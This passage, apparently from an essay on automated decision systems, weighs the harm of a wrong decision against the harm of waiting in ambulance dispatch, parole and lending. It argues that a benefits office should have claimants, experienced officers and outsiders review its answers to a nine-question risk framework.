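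The objection is stronger for an ambulance service, where a framework that automatically reserved every irreversible decision for a person would be dangerous. A wrong dispatch decision can cause a death, which seems to be a reason to reserve it for a person, but making every call wait for a person can also cause a death.

The questions still help in that case, because somebody has to compare the harm of a wrong decision with the harm of waiting. They also reveal different problems in different fields. A parole board can't release prisoners at random to test its model, so comparing the model with human judgement will be its hardest step. For a lender, it may matter more whether every other bank uses the same score, since a rejected borrower can otherwise try elsewhere.

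General questions also make it easy to choose a convenient answer. A manager who wants the savings can call a loss reversible, just as a Canadian department can choose the answers that lower its score. The office should therefore have claimants, experienced officers and somebody outside the department examine the answers before it starts using the software. An officer who has handled thousands of claims will know that earnings sometimes double because an employer paid two months' wages at once, and none of the nine questions would have led the managers to check for that.
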